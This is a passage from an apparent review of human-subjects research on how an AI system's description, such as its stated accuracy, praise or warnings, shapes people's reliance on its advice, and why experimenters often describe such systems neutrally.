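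Recommender systems and personal assistants were exceptions, because people preferred human-like descriptions of them. For recommender systems, they also expected the product with that description to give better output. But many participants said they chose based on the products, not the descriptions. Some distrusted both products and chose the one that could do less damage, for example a system that recommended hobbies over one that dealt with money. A forced choice like this can show which description people prefer, but not whether either description would make them follow bad advice.

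### Telling people about an AI's values

Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, measured behaviour directly. Their 149 participants, about half from India and half from the United States, each wrote two short texts on subjects such as a favourite food or a request for leave. As they typed, GPT-4o suggested the next few words, which they could accept or ignore. Some participants first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values, such as how important it rated family, work and religion. The chart was based on GPT-4o's answers to questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey.

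The AI's suggestions made up 36.4% of the final text among people who saw no chart and 23.8% among those who saw the chart just before writing. Two other groups answered questions about their own values before they saw a chart, and one of them saw the AI's values next to their own. Neither differed significantly from people who saw no chart. No group accepted a significantly smaller share of the suggestions it saw.

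The one clear result may have come from the order of the tasks rather than from the chart. People who saw no chart answered the questions about their own values before writing, while the group with the 23.8% share saw the chart and answered the questions after writing. Another group saw the chart and also answered the questions before writing, which makes it the fairer comparison, and it showed no significant reduction. The statistical test also treated each person's two texts as if different people had written them, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

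Still, people whose values differed more from those in the chart used less of the AI's text. Gao and colleagues found that most of the suggestions were neutral on those values, so people may have been reacting more to what they believed about the AI than to what it wrote. Whether using less of its text was better depends on the goal, and because a personal essay has no right answer, this experiment can't distinguish over-reliance from sensible use.

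### Expectation, attention or politeness

A description could produce these effects by changing what people expect. It could also direct their attention, so that someone who has read that a chatbot is caring notices its kind replies and overlooks the clumsy ones. Or people may guess what the researcher hopes to find from cues in the study, which psychologists call demand characteristics, and respond accordingly.

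Selective attention can't explain differences that appear before anyone has used the system, such as the gap in intelligence ratings between the oversold and undersold groups. That gap also narrowed with use, as we would expect if people had formed an expectation and then revised it. If they had mainly noticed whatever confirmed the description, the gap should have stayed the same or grown. The ELIZA result fits either explanation, because a program that produces nonsense both contradicts a flattering description and gives people few good responses to notice.

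It is harder to rule out that participants were trying to please the researchers. Most people who read that the GPT-3 chatbot was manipulative did not call it manipulative, as participants eager to please would have done if they took the description as a hint. Kloft and colleagues argue similarly that their negative group did slightly better with the AI "on", contrary to what they had been told to expect. But people may assume that researchers who test an AI want it to work, whatever the introduction says, and try a little harder when it is on.

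In the same experiment, people who said they hadn't believed in the AI sped up about as much as the others, which fits poorly with the expectation account. But only ten people rejected the AI outright, and the researchers asked about belief after revealing the deception, when people could easily claim to have seen through it.

A better test would show everyone the same recorded advice, so that a participant's tone couldn't change it, and would ask them to estimate the system's accuracy before and after seeing the advice. Half of the participants would earn money for a correct estimate. If the description affects their estimates much less than those of the unpaid participants, the unpaid participants were probably being polite. Participants would also list the mistakes they remembered. If those who read praise remember fewer mistakes than those who read criticism, although both groups saw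 the same ones, their attention differed. Expectation would be the likely explanation if the description affects the first estimate, still has an effect when participants are paid, and doesn't change how many mistakes they remember.

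## How experience corrects the first description

People who keep using a system see some of its advice turn out right or wrong, so the description they read at the start becomes only part of what they know about it. The description's remaining influence depends on how firmly they believed it and how much they have seen since.

### Combining a description with a record

Probability theory offers a simple rule for combining the two. Suppose someone expects an accuracy of *p* and holds that belief as firmly as if it came from *S* earlier cases. After seeing *c* right answers and *f* wrong ones, they should expect an accuracy of:

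(*S* × *p* + *c*) ÷ (*S* + *c* + *f*)

One person reads "90% accurate" and weighs this as heavily as twenty earlier cases, 18 right and 2 wrong. Another reads "60% accurate" and gives it the same weight, 12 right and 8 wrong. A third reads a neutral description and vaguely expects 70% accuracy, which carries the weight of only two cases (1.4 right and 0.6 wrong). These weights are illustrative. All three then see the system handle the same twenty new cases.

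| Description | Expected at first | After 11 of 20 right | After 16 of 20 right | After 20 of 20 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "90% accurate" | 90% | 29 ÷ 40 = 72.5% | 85% | 95% |
| "60% accurate" | 60% | 23 ÷ 40 = 57.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Neutral | 70% | 12.4 ÷ 22 = 56% | 79% | 97% |

The estimates of the two people who read a figure start 30 points apart and end 15 points apart, whatever the record. After a hundred cases the gap would be five points. The person who read the neutral description ends up closest to the record each time, because they began with only a weak expectation. Being close to the record helps only if the record is representative. A system that is 80% accurate in the long run will get 14 or fewer right out of 20 about one time in five, and the person who read the neutral description would then put its accuracy at 70% or less.

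Researchers can estimate *S* by asking people how accurate they would believe the system to be after one right answer and after one wrong answer. By the formula, the two replies differ by 1 ÷ (*S* + 1). The reader of the neutral description would move to 80% after a right answer or 47% after a wrong one, while the reader of "90% accurate" would move only to 90.5% or 85.7%. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) used this method, but many participants' replies were too inconsistent to yield a usable estimate.

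### The speed-dating experiments after feedback

Halfway through the first speed-dating experiment, participants saw their own score on the first twenty dates and the model's, which was always 80%. Yin and colleagues found that the accuracy stated at the start accounted for 3.6% of the variation in agreement in the first half and 0.7% in the second. For switching, the share fell from 6.1% to 1.4%.

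The description's share of the variation fell to about a quarter of its earlier value, which overstates the drop in its influence. That share depends on the square of the distance between groups, so the distance itself roughly halved. The illustrative weights also give a halving, but the match is partly luck, because how often people switch depends on their confidence as well as on their estimate of the model.

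In the second experiment, when the model had been right on all of the first twenty dates, people who had read that it was 90% accurate still followed it more than those who had read 60%, and the difference was nearly as clear as before the feedback. When the model had been right on only 55% of them, the difference was no longer detectable.

Neither experiment could compare a good record with a bad one, because the models with different records had made predictions about different dates. In the third experiment, 1,042 participants read that the model was 50% or 90% accurate, and saw it get 55%, 80% or 100% of the first twenty dates right. To allow a fair comparison, everyone then received the same predictions for the last twenty dates, 80% of which were right. People who had seen a better record switched to the model's answer more often, whichever accuracy figure they had read. The figure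 also affected how often people switched, even when they had seen a record of 55%.

This seems to contradict the second experiment, in which the stated figure had no detectable effect after people saw a 55% record. Yin and colleagues suggest that the difference between 60% and 90% was too small to detect there, while the difference between 50% and 90% was large enough. With the illustrative weights, someone who had read "50% accurate" would expect 52.5% after 11 right answers in 20. That is 20 points below someone who had read "90% accurate", compared with a 15-point gap for someone who had read "60% accurate". A stated 50% may also stand out because it is the accuracy of a coin toss. In the second experiment, the stated figure had less effect on people with the 55% model even before feedback, so a still weaker effect after feedback could easily have gone undetected with fewer than 200 people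 per group.

So a poor record probably weakens the influence of a description without removing it. The counting rule is too simple, though, because it predicts the same dilution for every record, and the perfect record in the second experiment diluted the effect very little. The rule also ignores that the figure may be wrong for the cases at hand. A system that was really 90% accurate would get 11 or fewer right in only about one of every 17,000 sets of 20 cases. Someone who sees such a result has good reason to discard the figure altogether.

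### Comparing the model with oneself

After the feedback in the first experiment, people in every group agreed with the model more often, including those who had read that it was 95% accurate and then learned that it had scored 80%. If the people in that group had only been revising their opinion of the model, they should have followed it less.

The same screen had also shown them their own score, which was nearly always lower than the model's. Someone who thinks they are right 92% of the time will keep their answer when a model they consider 90% accurate disagrees. If feedback lowers their estimate of their own accuracy to 65% and of the model's to 85%, they should start switching to the model's answers, even though they now consider the model less accurate than before.

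Yin and colleagues checked whether people were instead comparing their own score with the model's *stated* accuracy. They looked at people who had beaten the stated figure but not the model's actual score, such as someone who scored 70% when a model described as 60% accurate got 80% right. If these people were judging the model by its stated accuracy, they should have relied on it less. But those who had read 60% switched to the model's answer 11 to 15 percentage points more often than before.

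The one exception was the group who had read that the model was 90% accurate but saw it score 55%. Even those in this group who had scored below 55% themselves did not clearly increase their reliance. Their disappointment with the model may have offset what they learned about their own accuracy.

This analysis was exploratory, and every participant received feedback, so some of the increase might have happened without it as people got tired of the task. Still, the analysis supports a simple intervention that Yin and colleagues propose, having people try the task alone first to find out how good they are at it.

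### True and false figures without feedback

Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces*, tested what happens when an AI's stated accuracy is false. Participants judged whether pictures of faces were real or computer-generated, first 18 without help and then 18 with an AI's verdict. The AI was 60% or 90% accurate. Some participants saw a line above each picture saying the AI was 60% or 90% accurate, which was true for half of them and false for the other half. Each of the four combinations of actual and stated accuracy had 50 participants. The table shows how often people's answers agreed with the AI's.

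| AI's actual accuracy | No figure | Stated as 60% | Stated as 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55.8% | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| 90% | 62.8% | 62.4% | 65.4% |

For both AIs, stating an accuracy of 90% instead of 60% raised agreement by three or four points. Stating 60% made no difference compared with stating no accuracy. The speed-dating experiment produced the same pattern. But individuals varied so much that differences of three or four points between groups of 50 could be due to chance.

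The AI's actual accuracy seems to have mattered more than the stated figure. People agreed more with the 90% accurate AI even when they had read that it was 60% accurate, and Boyd and colleagues conclude that people can sense an AI's quality without any information about it. Much of this difference has a simpler explanation. Working alone, participants were right about 56.5% of the time. Someone who ignores the AI completely will still agree with it whenever both are right or both are wrong:

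- with the 60% accurate AI, 0.565 × 0.6 + 0.435 × 0.4 = 51% of the time;
- with the 90% accurate AI, 0.565 × 0.9 + 0.435 × 0.1 = 55% of the time.

About four of the six or seven points could therefore arise even if people had no sense of the AI's quality. Another group, whose AI was right only half the time, agreed with it on 57.3% of the faces. People who were given no accuracy figure agreed less often with the 60% accurate AI.

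The calculation also shows that people can learn little about a system when nobody gives them the correct answers, because they can only notice how often it agrees with them. In this experiment, the better AI would have agreed with participants on less than one more face out of 18 than the worse one. People who are good at the task can judge a system by how often it agrees with them, but they need its advice least.

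*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* tests this more directly, using conversations with a language model. The questions covered physics, probability, logic and facts, and people in a pilot study had answered only 47% of them correctly. Each participant discussed five questions with either a helpful version of the model, which argued for the right answer in each of the first four conversations, or an unhelpful version, which argued for the wrong answer in each. People who learned the correct answer after each conversation later followed the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the unhelpful model still persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the helpful one.

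The first four questions included two that the person had answered correctly and with the most confidence. The unhelpful model's advice contradicted these answers, yet without feedback even this didn't make people warier. When feedback did help, it was mostly by making people warier once they learned that the model was wrong. They had relied heavily on the model from the start, and a good record did little to raise their reliance further.

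### When accuracy changes

The counting rule assumes that a system's accuracy stays the same. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) had people say which colour was more common in each of 300 images made up of nearly equal numbers of blue and orange squares. After participants gave their first answer for an image, an automated aid gave advice. For one group its accuracy rose from 50% to 100% in steps of ten points, and for the other it fell from 100% to 50%. Participants knew only that the aid was not always accurate.

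By the end, both groups had received 225 correct recommendations out of 300. Someone who counted every case equally would estimate the aid's accuracy at about 75% in either group, but by then the aid had become perfect in one group and useless (50% accurate) in the other. If a system may have changed, people need to give recent cases more weight. An accuracy figure from before the change can mislead them just as old experience can.

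Participants rated their trust every ten images, and their ratings stayed flat in both groups. But the switch fraction drifted upwards when the aid was improving and downwards when it was getting worse. These two trends differed significantly from each other, though neither was significant alone. Holland and colleagues take this as evidence that reliance can follow a system's accuracy while trust stays the same.

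But people could produce this pattern without noticing any change in the aid. When an accurate aid disagrees with someone, that person is usually wrong, and people tend to be less sure of their wrong answers. So they will switch more often because more of the disagreements concern images they were unsure about. This would also explain why their trust didn't change. Their confidence in themselves didn't change either, and Holland and colleagues suspect that participants lacked the feedback to judge even their own performance.

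Holland and colleagues describe an earlier study by Rittenberg and others in which trust fell in both groups, even though the automation was improving in one of them. Its poor early performance in that group may have been hard to make up for.

### Advice that conflicts with the evidence

People can sometimes catch a system's mistakes without learning the correct answer, if they have other evidence to compare with its advice. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026), 218 people read the CVs of six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. From the introduction, they learned only that an algorithm would assist them. The algorithm rated each applicant's suitability from 0% to 100%, and participants then gave their own rating. The algorithm's ratings matched the assessment of a small panel of psychology students for three applicants and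 were 40% too low for the other three.

Participants' ratings differed from the algorithm's by an average of 26.9 points when it was wrong and 14.7 points when it was right. They also trusted it less when it was wrong, at 2.53 on a five-point scale compared with 2.97. In the statistical analysis, participants' surprise at the algorithm's rating accounted for all of the difference in trust and a little under half of the difference in their ratings.

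Hunsicker and colleagues conclude that violated expectations cause people to lose trust. This is plausible, but participants answered the questions about surprise and trust at the same time. Someone who had already lost trust in the algorithm might well say that its rating wasn't what they expected. The researchers also gave surprise this central role only after registering their original analysis plan.

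Surprise did not fully protect people from the errors. Hunsicker and colleagues think the low numbers still acted as an anchor and pulled people's ratings down. Some participants also saw a chart of how each qualification had affected the result. The charts contained the same error as the ratings, and one showed an above-average final grade counting heavily against the applicant. Anyone who compared the chart with the CV could have spotted this, but people who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong ratings than people who didn't. An explanation can therefore lead people to correct an error less than they would have using their own evidence.

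### Relearning what a confidence score means

Some systems attach a confidence score to each piece of advice. If the scores are consistently too high or too low, people can learn from experience to read them differently. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people. In each of 50 rounds, participants saw an AI's answer about which colour was more common among moving dots, along with its confidence score, and guessed whether the answer was right. The dots were evenly split between the colours, so only the confidence score could help. After each round, participants learned whether they had guessed correctly.

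The AI was right half the time in every version of the task, but its confidence scores worked differently:

| AI's confidence scores | Correct guesses, first 10 rounds | Correct guesses, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly accurate | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for inflated or modest scores within 50 rounds, and ended up doing as well as people whose AI had given accurate ones. Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula in which *c* is the AI's stated confidence and *v* is the chance that the person thinks the AI is right:

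log odds of *v* = *b* + *w* × log odds of *c*

Here *b* is the person's basic trust in the AI and *w* is how strongly they respond to its stated confidence. After each round, both change in proportion to how far the outcome differed from what the person expected. At a stated confidence of 50% the log odds are zero, so the person's estimate depends only on *b*. People started with a *b* of about 0.6, so they took "50% confident" to mean a 65% chance of being right. With the overconfident AI, *b* fell to −1.9, and they came to take the same score to mean a 13% chance.

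Reversed scores were much harder to learn. In the last twenty rounds, 44% of people who saw them still guessed correctly no more than 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in the other versions. They had stopped treating high confidence as a good sign, but had not learned to treat it as a bad one. Through experience, people can more easily learn how much to rely on a description than learn that its opposite is true.

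The conditions were close to ideal for learning. Participants got feedback immediately and had no answer of their own to defend, and the scores separated right from wrong advice so well that a perfect learner could have reached 97%. With slower feedback or noisier scores, people would presumably take much longer to learn to correct for a system's overconfidence.

### Slow learning and beliefs that spread

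Even with immediate feedback, people's stated beliefs change less than the counting rule requires. Biswas and colleagues had 240 people work with one simulated AI on ten rounds of each of three tasks. The AI was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. In each round, people chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, learned the correct answer, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time. Their estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the rule required.

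This average is misleading. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), a reanalysis of the data by the same researchers, found that people didn't change their estimate in 67.3% of rounds. When they did change it, they moved it almost exactly as far as the rule required. They were more likely to change it when the outcome was further from what they expected.

Leaving an estimate alone can be sensible. Someone who gives "90% accurate" the weight of twenty cases should raise their estimate by only half a point after another right answer, a change small enough to leave unreported. But people who never changed an estimate in any of the three tasks started about 30 points away from the AI's real accuracy and were just as far off at the end, while the others had reduced their error to 21 points. The data can't show whether the first group failed to learn or didn't bother to report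 what they had learned.

People's beliefs about the AI's accuracy in one task also affected their expectations in the next. Biswas and colleagues found that people who ended a task with an estimate ten points higher started the next one with an estimate three to four points higher. Part of this may reflect lasting differences between people, since some are more optimistic about AI whatever the task. But the order of the tasks was random, and people also expected more of the AI after a task in which it had done well. People handed over more decisions to the AI when they thought it was more accurate.

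Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That standard seems too strict, since the AI was the same each time and a system that does well on one task may well be better than average on others. People also took some account of the change of task, raising their estimates more for trip planning and picture questions than for grammar. In this experiment, though, success at one task was a poor guide to the next. For someone who moved from picture questions to grammar, the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to 30%, and the introduction to the new task gave no warning of this.

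## Why experimenters describe the system neutrally

A stated accuracy percentage or a sentence of praise can change how much people rely on an AI, and people revise that first impression only slowly as they use the system. Many researchers who want to study something other than the description, such as whether explanations help or whether experts notice mistakes, therefore describe the system neutrally.

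### Physicians and a useless classification

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, used a neutral description to test whether physicians would notice that an AI was wrong. They recruited 120 physicians online and analysed the answers of the 105 who passed both attention checks. These 105 had 13 years of experience on average. The physicians imagined treating a fictitious disease with a drug that was still under development and not yet proven effective. They read that an AI had classified each patient as having high or low sensitivity to the drug, and that highly sensitive patients were more likely to improve with it. The researchers told them nothing else about the AI, because "trustworthy and authority effects might depend on how an AI system is framed".

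Each physician saw 60 patients, 30 with each label. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The classification was useless, since 70% of patients with either label recovered with the drug and 20% recovered without it. At the end, the physicians rated how effective the drug was for each type of patient, on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct answer was 50 for both types, the difference between 70% and 20%.

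A second experiment, with 118 other physicians, used a drug that didn't work. Seventy percent of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct answer was zero.

| Experiment | AI's label | Patients given the drug | Judged effectiveness | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| 1 | Lowly sensitive | 56% | 51 | 50 |
| 2 | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
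| 2 | Lowly sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The labels influenced how the physicians judged the drug in both experiments. In the first, they judged it almost perfectly for patients labelled as having low sensitivity and overrated it for the others. In the second, they overrated a worthless drug for everyone, but more so for patients labelled as highly sensitive.

The evidence against the labels was harder to read than it sounds, because the physicians' own choices affected it. In the first experiment, they gave the drug to so many more of the highly sensitive patients that these patients really did recover more often:

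- highly sensitive: 0.89 × 70% + 0.11 × 20% = about 65% recovered;
- lowly sensitive: 0.56 × 70% + 0.44 × 20% = about 48% recovered.

A physician who compared the two types of patient, rather than treated and untreated patients, would have thought the AI was right. This can't explain the second experiment, in which 70% of both types recovered whatever the physicians did. But a typical physician in that experiment still saw about 16 high-sensitivity patients and about 8 low-sensitivity patients recover after taking the drug. Vinas and colleagues suggest that frequent coincidences like these create the illusion that a drug works.

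### What the neutral text allows the researchers to conclude

The physicians had read no claim that the AI was accurate or that experts had built it. If they had, a critic could say that the researchers had persuaded them to trust it. Because the description was neutral, Vinas and colleagues can conclude that physicians will follow a wrong classification when told only that an AI produced it. The physicians' existing beliefs still played a part, and Vinas and colleagues suspect that most of the physicians assumed somebody had validated the system.

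The experiments can't show whether it mattered that the classification came from an AI, because no physicians saw the same labels from another source. In *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025) had given almost the same task to online participants and psychology students without mentioning AI. These participants also judged the drug more effective for patients with the favourable label. The later study with physicians changed both the participants and the source of the labels, so comparing the two studies can't show the effect of either change.

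The 2025 study also offers evidence that a description can keep affecting people's judgements after they have seen outcomes for themselves. Some participants in its first experiment had a generous budget for the drug and gave it to both types of patient at rates that did not differ significantly. They therefore saw similar outcomes for both types, yet still judged the drug more effective for patients labelled highly sensitive. Their judgements must have come partly from the description they had read at the start.

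In the first experiment with physicians, participants also rated how reliable the AI's classification had been. The average was 3.65 out of 5, where 3 meant "neutral" and 4 "somewhat reliable". The physicians gave this rating after they had seen all 60 patients, so it reflects both their initial assumptions and what they thought they had learned from the cases, where their own choices had made the labels look right. It therefore doesn't measure the trust that the neutral description alone produced. Physicians with a more positive attitude to AI tended to give higher ratings (a correlation of .374).

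The ratings had no detectable relation to how closely physicians followed the labels. Perhaps trust mattered little, and physicians followed the labels because they had no other information about a patient. Or perhaps a single question with five possible answers, asked afterwards, was too rough to detect the relation. Vinas and colleagues dropped the question from the second experiment, so we don't know how reliable the AI seemed to physicians who had been giving patients a drug that didn't work.

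Bhattacharya and colleagues asked most of their participants the question at the end because asking before the task, though it would have measured the physicians' prior expectation, might have changed what they did next.

### How other researchers try to hold trust constant

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues studied when explanations stop people from accepting wrong advice. They thought people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. In their first study, 340 people looked for the correct exit from a maze, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. For half of them, the AI also highlighted its route. The highlighting reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, where checking the advice unaided was hardest, but not in the smaller ones.

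Vasconcelos and colleagues could attribute this result to effort only if differences in trust had not affected it. They gave no accuracy figure, because earlier research had found that stating a system's accuracy changes people's trust in it. They called the system "the AI" and its answers "suggestions", and emphasised that people could reject them. They also gave no feedback during the main part of the study, since seeing an algorithm make mistakes can strongly affect people's opinion of it.

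Participants still had a fair idea of the AI's accuracy because they had first practised with it and received feedback. In the version with small and medium mazes, it was right on eight of the ten practice mazes. The researchers did not tell participants how accurate the AI was, but let everyone see about the same accuracy during practice. This seems better than leaving people to guess, because it gave the groups a shared basis for trust.

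Their wording was not strictly neutral, though. They chose "suggestions" to counteract the belief that machines are nearly perfect, and reminding people that they can reject advice encourages them to do so. Everyone read the same words, so the comparison between people with and without highlighting is fair. But both groups might have over-relied on the advice more if the wording had been more neutral.

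Bhattacharya and colleagues likewise wrote only "the AI" in their lie-detection experiment and avoided human-like language, which they feared would inflate trust. This precaution has no downside, but there is less evidence for it than for withholding accuracy figures. Inie and colleagues found no overall preference for products with human-like descriptions, whereas a high stated accuracy clearly raised reliance in the speed-dating experiment.

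### When the description becomes a second cause

*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* warns that researchers may bias people's expectations by how they describe their own technology before a test. Suppose one group uses a system introduced as "our new AI, which adapts to your needs" and another uses one introduced as "the standard program". If the first group does better, the cause could be either the system or its introduction.

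Researchers can solve this problem by giving both groups the same description, even one that isn't neutral. If both groups read the same praise, the praise alone can't explain why one did better. Neutral wording matters more when the level of reliance is itself the finding, as in the experiments with physicians. Every physician read the same text, so if it had praised the system, comparing physicians with each other could not have removed the effect of that praise.

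A neutral text is also useful as a baseline. Kloft and colleagues used no neutral text in their sham-AI experiments and recommend that future studies include a "rather neutral and minimal AI description".

### When the description reveals what the researcher expects

The psychologist Martin Orne introduced the idea of demand characteristics, the cues from which participants guess what a researcher hopes to find. According to *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings*, Orne was struck by how helpful participants were. They believed in science and tried to advance it by being a "good subject". *The Game Within the Game* points out that such cues can appear anywhere people learn about a study, including its advertisement and instructions.

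A description of an AI can easily contain a clue about what the researcher wants to see. If participants read that a system "sometimes makes serious mistakes", they may guess that the researcher wants to see whether they catch the mistakes. They might then try to help by rejecting more of the system's advice, even if their opinion of it hasn't changed.

Telling participants what to expect can change their responses, so this worry is reasonable, but the effect is usually small. In *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, Coles and colleagues combined 252 results from 52 studies that did this. On average, responses moved toward the stated hypothesis by about a fifth of a standard deviation, though the effect varied a good deal between studies.

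In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect among 2,252 experienced online participants. In one experiment, people divided a dollar between themselves and a stranger. Some first read that the researchers expected them to give more than usual, some read that the researchers expected less, and some read neither.

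| What people read | Thought the researchers predicted generous giving | Average gift |
|---|---|---|
| "Give more" expected | 57% | 35 cents |
| No expectation stated | 14% | 32 cents |
| "Give less" expected | 7% | 31 cents |

The cues changed what people thought the study was about, but the gifts did not differ significantly. Experiments with a moral dilemma and with attitudes toward social groups gave similar results. Woodley and colleagues conclude that demand is unlikely to fully explain an effect larger than a fifth of a standard deviation in studies like theirs. None of the three tasks involved AI advice. If the same limit holds in studies of AI advice, demand can't account for most of the effect of stated accuracy in the speed-dating experiment, which was about half a standard deviation.

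Direct requests have stronger effects. Woodley and colleagues cite experiments by de Quidt and others in which telling people "You will do us a favor if you do X" shifted their behaviour by 0.23 to 1.06 standard deviations, although a later study found much weaker effects. An introduction that asks people to use the AI's advice, or to be careful with it, is closer to such a request than one that only describes the system. Researchers worried about demand effects should therefore remove instructions about how much to rely on the AI before they revise the adjectives that describe it.

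### When the description changes what the treatment does

The effect of a treatment can depend on how the AI system is described, which statisticians call an interaction. Suppose a researcher tests a training session that shows people how often they are wrong. Before the training they are 85% sure of their answers, and afterwards 75% sure. They follow the AI whenever they think it is more likely to be right than they are. The table shows what they do when the AI disagrees with them.

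| AI accuracy people expect from the description | Without training | With training | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Keep own answer | Keep own answer | None |
| 80% | Keep own answer | Follow the AI | Everyone switches |
| 95% | Follow the AI | Follow the AI | None |

The training lowers people's confidence by ten points in every row, but it changes their decisions in only one. Real people differ in their confidence and expectations, so the contrast would be less stark. But a researcher who introduced the AI with strong praise or a strong warning could wrongly conclude that the training was useless.

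Even when researchers describe the system neutrally, participants bring some expectation about its accuracy, and the treatment's effect still depends on that expectation. A neutral description only avoids pushing the expectation to an extreme, where many treatments stop making a difference.

### When the description leaves no room for an effect

Suppose that people accept 70% of an AI's advice after a neutral description, and that a new way of presenting the advice raises this to 80%. If praise for the AI has already raised acceptance to 95%, the new presentation can add at most five points, half as much as before, because acceptance can't exceed 100%. Researchers call this a ceiling effect.

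In practice the loss would probably be greater, because a few people will refuse advice regardless. A rise in acceptance from 70% to 80% multiplies the odds by 1.71 (from 2.33 to 4). If the treatment multiplies the odds by the same factor for people who already accept 95% of advice, their odds rise from 19 to 32.6 and their acceptance rate rises only two points, to 97%.

Such a small effect is also much harder to detect. If each person makes one decision, a study needs about 290 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 70% to 80%. For the rise from 95% to 97%, it needs about 1,500.

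A warning can cause the same problem by pushing acceptance too low. If it cuts acceptance to 5%, a treatment meant to reduce over-reliance has almost nothing left to reduce. Praise would leave that treatment plenty of room, so a neutral description doesn't always make an effect easiest to find.

Even with a neutral description, people may rely on the system so much that there is little room for an increase. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive, so that figure could have risen by at most 11 percentage points. A similar limit may have affected the 2025 experiments by Vinas and colleagues. People with a generous budget treated more of the less sensitive patients than people with a tight budget did, but both groups often treated patients labelled highly sensitive, at rates that did not differ significantly. People with a tight budget may also have saved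 their money for these patients.

The task can also limit the room for an effect. When a question has two possible answers, someone guessing at random will agree with wrong advice half the time. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave their mazes four exits partly for this reason, which reduced agreement by guessing to 25%.

### Why random assignment is not enough

Random assignment makes the groups in an experiment similar on average before the treatment begins. If they differ afterwards by more than chance would explain, the treatment is the likely cause. But random assignment can't cancel out the influence of a description that everyone reads.

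In the training example, a researcher could tell ten thousand people that the AI is 95% accurate and then randomly assign them to training or no training. The experiment would correctly show that training doesn't change the decisions of people who expect 95% accuracy, but it would be a mistake to conclude that training doesn't work for people who expect less.

The same is true of a ceiling. Both groups start at 95%, so the comparison is fair, but the treatment can add at most five points. Adding participants makes the estimate of the reduced effect more precise but can't recover the other five points.

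### Three introductions to the same system

Here are three invented introductions to a loan task like the one used by He and colleagues. The first is neutral, and the second and third each add two sentences to it.

| Type | Text |
|---|---|
| Neutral | You will decide whether to accept or reject ten loan applications. After you give your answer, you will see the recommendation of an AI system. You can then keep your answer or change it. |
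| Trust-raising | The neutral text, followed by: "The system uses one of the most advanced AI models available. Leading banks helped to develop it." |
| Trust-lowering | The neutral text, followed by: "The system is an early prototype. It can make serious mistakes, so check its recommendations carefully." |

Neither addition includes an accuracy figure, and both could be true of the same system. The neutral text covers only what will happen and what people can do. It mentions both keeping and changing an answer, so it doesn't suggest that either is expected. The trust-raising text includes reasons to think well of the system, and people may infer from the banks' involvement that it is accurate. The trust-lowering text combines a claim about the system with an instruction on how to behave, so if it reduced reliance, we wouldn't know which part was responsible.

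Even a neutral description requires small choices of wording. "Recommendation" sounds a little more authoritative than "suggestion", and "AI system" will remind many people of chatbots they have used. Researchers can't avoid such associations entirely, but they can use the same words throughout and publish the full text so that others can judge it.

### Testing whether the instructions caused the result

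Sometimes a neutral description isn't practical, because the explanation is part of what researchers want to study. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested an AI that sometimes withholds its advice. People need some explanation for the missing advice, so the researchers combined the explanation and the experience of going without advice into a single treatment. They tried versions of the instructions on 360 people until readers understood them well and found them clear and credible.

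In the experiment, 455 people each made eight decisions about personal finance and never learned whether they were right. The AI gave one group advice on every decision and showed the other "No advice available" on two of the eight. All the advice was sound. On the last two decisions, the 115 people who rated their own financial expertise highest accepted 53.3% of the advice if the AI had sometimes abstained, compared with 38.2% if it had always advised. Among everyone else, abstention seemed to lower acceptance from 73.4% to 68.1%, but that difference was not significant.

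Both groups had read favourable introductions with the same structure. One introduction praised an AI that advises on every decision, and the other an AI that advises only when its advice would be highly valuable. The second introduction made a stronger claim because it called each recommendation "high-confidence, high-value input". The self-rated experts might have accepted more advice because of that wording, even if the abstentions had no effect. Wolczynski and colleagues checked this possibility in three ways.

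They looked first at what the experts did before the AI had abstained at all. By then they had read the instructions, so any effect of the text alone should already have appeared. The comparison covers only decisions on which the experts' first answer was wrong:

| Self-rated experts | Accepted advice before the first abstention | Accepted advice afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI sometimes abstains | 60.6% | 67.2% |
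| AI always advises | 56.7% | 41.4% |

(For the group that always received advice, the dividing point was the first decision on which the AI recommended an alternative in place of abstaining.)

The early gap of 3.9 points could easily be due to chance, but it is based on so few decisions that the check is weak. Given the reported standard error, the instructions alone could have lowered the experts' acceptance by about 24 points or raised it by about 26, which is as much as the later gap. The gap grew after the first abstention, but growth this large would arise by chance about one time in eight. An analysis of all participants provides stronger support, because the effect of abstention changed over time in a significantly different way for experts than for everyone else.

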